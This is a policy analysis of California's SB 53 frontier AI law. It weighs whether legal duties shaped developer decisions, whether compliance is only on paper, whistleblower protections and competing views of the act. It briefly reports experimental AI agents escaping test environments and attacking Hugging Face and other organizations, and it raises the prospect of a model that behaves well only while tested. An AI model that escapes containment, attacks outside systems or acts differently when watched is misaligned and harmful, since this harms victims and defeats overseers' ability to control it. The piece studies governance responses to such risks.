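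The clearest way for a legal duty to change development decisions is to make a developer's official framework legally binding. If the framework requires a halt at a certain capability level and a new model reaches that level, an executive who wants to continue now has to overrule the safety team and also hear from the company's lawyer that continuing would break the law.

This mechanism probably didn't operate in its simple form on August 7, because OpenAI had omitted the rule requiring a halt from its official SB 53 framework.

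The mechanism fits the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra somewhat better, because OpenAI's legal framework promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. After internal tests went badly, releasing the model would have left evidence that a prosecutor could compare with that promise. OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, so the promise didn't force it to cancel, but it may have made approving the launch less comfortable.

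Legal duties may also have influenced the expansion of monitoring. OpenAI listed continuous monitoring among the security measures in its legal framework in May, then acknowledged in August that its model monitoring hadn't covered every run that used tools. A lawyer who compared the two statements would have wanted wider coverage, but so would an engineer who had just learned about an attack that nobody was monitoring. And the May promise may have meant watching networks for intruders rather than watching models for misbehavior.

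A duty to report incidents could change a company's decisions by making it look for incidents. To meet a 15-day deadline, staff must notice an event, decide whether it qualifies and tell someone senior, who may then stop the work. OpenAI went well beyond this when it reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, although SB 53 doesn't require developers to notify victims.

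Other legal pressures arose at about the same time. On August 2, five days before the Astra announcement, the EU gained the power to fine developers. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The White House was developing a process for evaluating models before release. An article covering the Astra halt on the website of Rep. Lieu, a California congressman, described a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

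OpenAI may have paused partly to influence these efforts, or to look responsible while officials considered them. Either would be an effect of threatened law, not of a duty already in force. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay the release. This suggests that the official saw the notice as voluntary, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave it.

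### What internal evidence would show

The best evidence that a law influenced a decision would date from before the decision. An August 6 email in which a lawyer warned that further work on Astra would violate a statute would be strong evidence. A September memo that listed SB 53 among several reasons would be weaker, because its author could have added the law afterward to make the company look responsible.

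The details of a pause could also help explain the decision. The incidents probably drove it if security engineers chose which work to stop based on the chance of an escape, while a legal duty is a more likely cause if lawyers chose based on the scope of the official framework. Minutes of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might show whether members discussed a legal limit. If weeks of planning documents never mentioned a statute, that would be some evidence against a legal effect.

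California's lawsuit may bring some of these documents into public view, although the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Attorney-client privilege could also keep the most useful evidence secret, since a lawyer's advice to stop is usually confidential. Prosecutors will mainly look for warnings that OpenAI ignored, and they have little reason to collect examples of staff changing a plan because of the law.

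Independent reviewers could approach the question more neutrally. Anthropic plans to work with METR on a review of its incidents. A reviewer with access to staff could ask who first proposed each pause and what reason they gave. Staff might misremember, so their accounts would be more useful if the reviewer could check them against messages from the time.

### Why the timing cannot settle the question

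SB 53 applied to every large frontier developer on the same day, so there is no obvious comparison group like those in the studies of mines and water utilities.

Comparing OpenAI's pauses before and after January 2026 would misleadingly suggest that the law had a large effect. The August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Forlini. But OpenAI had also never designated a model Critical before Astra, and its agents hadn't attacked another company before that summer, as far as the public knows. Similarly, the Los Angeles restaurant grades once looked effective because they began just as a salmonella outbreak was ending.

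The public record may also exaggerate the change. Anthropic disclosed its February and April decisions months later, in a post about its response to the summer's incidents. Developers may have quietly discarded training runs in earlier years too. If public attention or transparency laws make companies more willing to disclose their pauses, the number of known pauses will rise even if the real number doesn't.

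### Comparisons that could help

Smaller frontier developers provide one possible comparison, since those below $500 million in revenue don't have to publish or follow a framework. If they responded to similar incidents the same way large developers did, the framework duty would look less important. But they would also have less powerful models and less money for safety staff, so a difference wouldn't necessarily be due to the law.

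Following one developer as its revenue passed the threshold would be better. The act uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the developer's new duties would begin in January. Researchers could see whether its testing and release decisions changed then or earlier, as its business grew. There are too few frontier developers for a reliable average, but even one case with internal documents would be informative.

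Researchers could also compare similar events before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, and critics accused it of skipping a required safeguard. These events do not suggest that the law made OpenAI more careful, but biological and cyber risks call for different safeguards, and two events are far too few to establish a trend.

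Researchers could also compare how reliably OpenAI keeps the promises in its official SB 53 framework with how reliably it keeps equally demanding promises that appear only in its voluntary policy. If legal duty matters, the company should keep the SB 53 promises more reliably. Researchers would need to judge which promises were equally demanding and get access to records of what staff did.

If 2027 passes without another major incident, the expanded monitoring will provide a simpler test of whether legal duties affect OpenAI's decisions. Public attention will fade, but OpenAI will still pay for the computing. If it then cuts back only the monitoring that no law or legal framework requires, legal duty will be a more convincing explanation than it was in August 2026.

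## How far the findings carry over to frontier AI

Most of the evidence on paper compliance comes from employers, factories, hospitals and restaurants. Four conditions in frontier AI make paper compliance more likely, and five make it less likely.

| Condition in frontier AI | Earlier finding it bears on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed measure of catastrophic risk | The duties that changed conduct had outcomes somebody could count | Strong, toward paper |
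| Developers write their own rules | Self-written pollution plans worked, but cutting waste also saved money | Moderate, toward paper |
| Small fines, large gains from speed | Deterrence depends mostly on losses other than the fine | Moderate, toward paper |
| Regulators with few technical staff | New York City found one problem with hiring audits where state auditors found 17 | Strong, toward paper |
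| Few companies, under close watch | Polluters kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely | Moderate, against paper |
| Experts read each document | Outside readers caught missing and empty documents, but not false ones | Moderate, against paper |
| Staff speak publicly | Complaint handlers relabeled legal problems in private | Moderate, against paper |
| Visible incidents | Mine owners' share prices fell after danger orders became public | Strong for cyberattacks, weak for hidden risks |
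| Leaders ask for constraints | Companies announced pay plans and buybacks they didn't carry out | Weak, against paper |

### Conditions that favor paper compliance

The lack of a measure of results matters most, because the other three conditions would do less damage if outsiders could see results. But researchers could study only duties with measurable outcomes, so they can't say whether duties in unmeasured fields failed or worked unnoticed.

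Some AI risks are also easier to measure than others. OpenAI can count how often a model attacks surrounding systems in a simulation, and an auditor could repeat the test. Measuring how much a model would help a terrorist release an engineered disease is much harder, because the conclusive test would be a real attack. The results from Gujarat's pollution audits therefore apply better to cyber risk than to biological risk.

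Like the factories that wrote pollution plans, a developer can benefit from following its own rules if they stop its agents from damaging customers' systems, but not if they delay a profitable model. Developers also decide some questions that look like matters of law. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises companies' general counsel to define terms that SB 53 leaves undefined, such as "discover". A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If a company decides that it hasn't discovered an incident until a senior lawyer confirms it, engineers could investigate for weeks before the 15 days begin.

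The small fine matters less because a developer can also lose money in other ways. The Associated Press reports that California wants OpenAI to give up profits under older laws, and that at least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users. But such losses discourage paper compliance only if they result from breaking a safety promise, and the eight states are mainly concerned with the chatbot's effects on children and vulnerable adults.

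The regulators lack powers as well as staff. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear authority to make a company change its behavior, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no violation of the law. The Attorney General must also weigh AI cases against consumer protection, antitrust, environmental and civil rights work, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, and violations that his office has no time for go unpunished.

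### Conditions that work against it

California has very few companies to monitor under SB 53. In late January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers under the law, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold. According to the Stanford article, no existing model had reached the computing threshold. Sources can disagree about this because outsiders often can't check how much computing a developer used. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends new definitions, whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

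Anthropic published a framework for the California law despite uncertainty about coverage, so that uncertainty hasn't had the effect it had on New York City's hiring law. But inspectors watched the polluters that kept their promises, while most of the people watching AI developers are journalists, nonprofits and academics, who have no right to enter the developers' buildings. They also can't read some of the most useful documents, because SB 53 exempts internal-use summaries, incident reports and safety employees' reports from the state's public records law.

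A visible accident can make officials act when a filing wouldn't. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that, after a summer of incidents, Governor Newsom signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. This response differs from the public quiescence that Murray Edelman expected after a law had passed. But unlike a cyberattack, which has a victim who notices it, a model that behaved well only while its developer was testing it might give outsiders nothing to notice until it caused serious harm.

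Executives' requests for constraints deserve the least weight. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed September's voluntary White House accord. Less than a year earlier, the nonprofit newsroom San Francisco Public Press had reported that he and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put millions of dollars into a political group that sought to weaken New York's AI bill. He may have changed his mind after the Hugging Face attack. But there is some evidence for taking volunteers seriously, since facilities that volunteered to police themselves followed through more often than those that promised to do so under threat.

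### What insiders can safely report

Outside readers are worst at detecting when a detailed document doesn't match what staff do. An employee can detect this easily if, for example, she saw a ten-day test end after two days.

AI staff have been unusually willing to speak up. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, while the law offered him little protection.

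SB 53 protects some of these people for some disclosures. What it calls a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Combined with California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force, the act protects reports to managers and public authorities as follows:

| Who reports | Violation of SB 53 | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Smaller danger that breaks no law |
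|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Other employee | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

LawAI thinks some long-term contractors might persuade a court to treat them as employees. Neither law expressly protects anyone who goes to the press.

The procedural rules favor covered employees. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an employee who sues for retaliation must show only that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who reports through the anonymous internal channel, and share those reports with directors every quarter.

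The Public Press argued in December 2025 that late amendments had made these protections misleading. A California Assembly analysis from July describes protection for "employees and contractors", but between September 2 and 5, legislators removed contractors and limited the new protections to staff in safety roles. The Public Press argued that anyone else could still lose their job for raising an alarm. It also claimed that employees were protected only if harm had already occurred or they had correctly predicted a catastrophe.

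The objection about who qualifies is largely right, but the one about timing isn't. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines what companies must report. A covered employee may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk, so she can report it before any harm occurs. Any employee may report a violation of the act, such as a broken framework commitment, even if it has harmed nobody. When the Public Press asked Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, about timing, he said he thought protection applied "before or after", and the statute supports him.

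Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The act requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof, but LawAI agrees that its high threshold for a catastrophe may deter whistleblowers. A bill before Congress would protect AI workers who report any "substantial and specific" danger to the public, a test that Sayidali and colleagues consider considerably broader than the act's.

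Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which cosponsored SB 53, defended the compromise. He said that some people could use very broad protection unfairly, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets and being "dragged in public". His argument would be stronger if the act protected disclosures to newspapers, but it protects covered employees' reports to managers, the Attorney General and federal authorities, and the state doesn't have to release those reports.

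The late changes are some evidence of symbolic legislation, because legislators considered a broader protection and then narrowed it days before the vote. But the protections that survived are real, though narrow. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. It isn't clear who asked for which cut.

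The Hugging Face attack is a useful test case. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed in June 2026 that experimental agents could escape their test environment. She might have struggled to show a danger of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI had said in its framework that it ran models in isolated environments with restricted network access, so she could have reported a possible violation, whether or not she worked in safety. She would have needed only reasonable cause to believe the framework applied to experimental models, even if OpenAI's lawyers later argued that it didn't.

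If the framework had promised only "appropriate" precautions, the whistleblower would have had much less to report. A vague framework therefore weakens the whistleblower protections as well as the duty to comply.

Retaliation may still deter people who qualify. LawAI notes that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for it, though an employee can also sue for damages. A company may be able to work out who used an anonymous channel if few people have access to it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof might help the employee in a dispute like this, but child-safety concerns would probably not count as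 reports of catastrophic risk.

Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that employees have few concerns or that they don't trust the law.

### Three views of SB 53

People who agree on what SB 53 says still disagree about whether it is enough. Stanford Law School's article argues that it isn't, because it requires companies to describe what they do but not to prove that it prevents catastrophes. The author writes that a law like this wouldn't have prevented Chernobyl but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". The companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, from January 2026, rates the act's coverage of ten principles of responsible AI as partial on three,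 vague on five and absent on two. It concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions".

The natural experiments support this argument better than the ratings do. Mailed water reports and published mine records worked in industries that already had binding standards and inspectors. Disclosure there pressed companies to meet a limit, but SB 53 sets no such limit for developers. Only the pollution plans worked largely without binding standards and inspectors.

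The ratings are less persuasive. A law about catastrophes loses points for omitting intellectual property in training data, which has little to do with engineered diseases or escaped models. The phrase "disclosure of intentions" also understates what the act requires, since a large developer must follow its published framework.

In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that SB 53's main advantage is its narrowness. It says nobody yet agrees on which model behavior is dangerous, so detailed rules would be based on hypothetical harms. Disclosure, in its view, lets companies experiment while the state collects the information to write better rules.

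California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required shutdown controls, a requirement that critics called technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The state is only now looking into kill switches. A mandate in 2024 might have led developers to certify controls that didn't work, but it might also have made them start the research two years sooner.

The foundation acknowledges two problems. If algorithms become twice as efficient every 16 months, as it says they often have, then in 32 months a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with a quarter of the computing and fall below the threshold. Quarterly risk summaries could also become routine, since large developers must file them even when nothing has changed. The foundation says the reports should be judged by whether they reveal meaningful patterns in how models behave and help the state respond.

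The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace treats this informational purpose as central. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way out, because developers design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned. Carnegie's use of this defense predates the incidents of 2026, since Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called the act's transparency measures "evidence-generating".

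Singer and colleagues accept that the checking of developers' claims is underdeveloped. They say California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which may help. Others who thought about how to check developers' claims now work for two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

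### How a law could succeed by informing the government

If Carnegie is right about SB 53's purpose, the law could succeed without changing any development decision in its first years. A developer might file summaries that its engineers never read, and officials might still learn enough from them to write a better law.

To show that this had happened, supporters would need to point to a later rule or official decision that relied on something the state learned from a filing and wouldn't otherwise have known. For example, quarterly summaries might show that one developer's test for loss of control repeatedly missed problems that another developer's test found, and the legislature might then require the better test. Smaller signs could come earlier, such as officials questioning a developer about a summary, or changes to the narrow definition of a critical safety incident after staff saw what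 it left out.

The first public evidence is due by January 1, 2027, when the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the act's definitions. The Office of Emergency Services must also begin annual reports on critical safety incidents that month. Those reports will be anonymized and aggregated, and because there are so few developers, the office may have to omit most of the useful detail to avoid identifying any of them.

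There is little evidence for this view so far. Officials acted on the Hugging Face attack because it was public. In his November complaint, the Attorney General wrote that the extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press. His office also says that OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions" about such incidents, the Los Angeles Times reports. If these allegations are right, the state's main enforcer still lacked the facts he wanted after more than ten months under a transparency law. The Office of Emergency Services may have learned more from confidential filings, but the public can't tell.

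False filings could also leave the government worse informed than no filings would. A legislator who believed Gujarat's original audits, for example, would have seen no need for a stricter law. Anyone who defends SB 53 as a source of evidence therefore has as much reason to want independent checks as the Stanford critics do.

### Whether this favors technical research over governance

Companies can turn laws into paperwork, but the same kind of duty worked or failed depending on its design and enforcement, as the audits in Gujarat did. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that someone deciding where to work or donate would do more good by choosing technical safety research over governance.

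Results like this may be a reason to shift effort from passing new transparency laws to implementing existing ones. LawAI calls faithful implementation "the next step" and says both state agencies need specialized expertise. Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, to shape the state's approach for years. A few technically skilled officials might therefore have a lot of influence, though nobody has measured how much.

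Technical research can also go unused. A developer under deadline pressure can ignore a new monitoring method as easily as it can ignore a policy. OpenAI had monitoring tools before the July attack, but it wasn't using them on the model that broke into Hugging Face.

To show that technical work is the better choice, its supporters would need evidence that developers adopt safety methods without legal pressure, even when the methods take extra time or computing power. They would also need to compare the effect of adding one researcher with that of adding one official or auditor. An extra person may matter most at an understaffed agency, so the fact that laws have had little effect on average doesn't settle the comparison.

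Supporters of governance work have to show that the people implementing these laws have enough discretion to affect what developers do. Officials in Sacramento can't reject a weak framework, however expert they are, so the case may be stronger for auditing in Illinois or for the EU's AI Office. Supporters also need evidence that better-designed checks work where outcomes are hard to measure, and some reason to expect that legislators won't weaken a good design in the last week of a session.

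Research on measuring dangerous capabilities may be valuable on either view, because an auditor needs a repeatable test to show that a developer's report is wrong.
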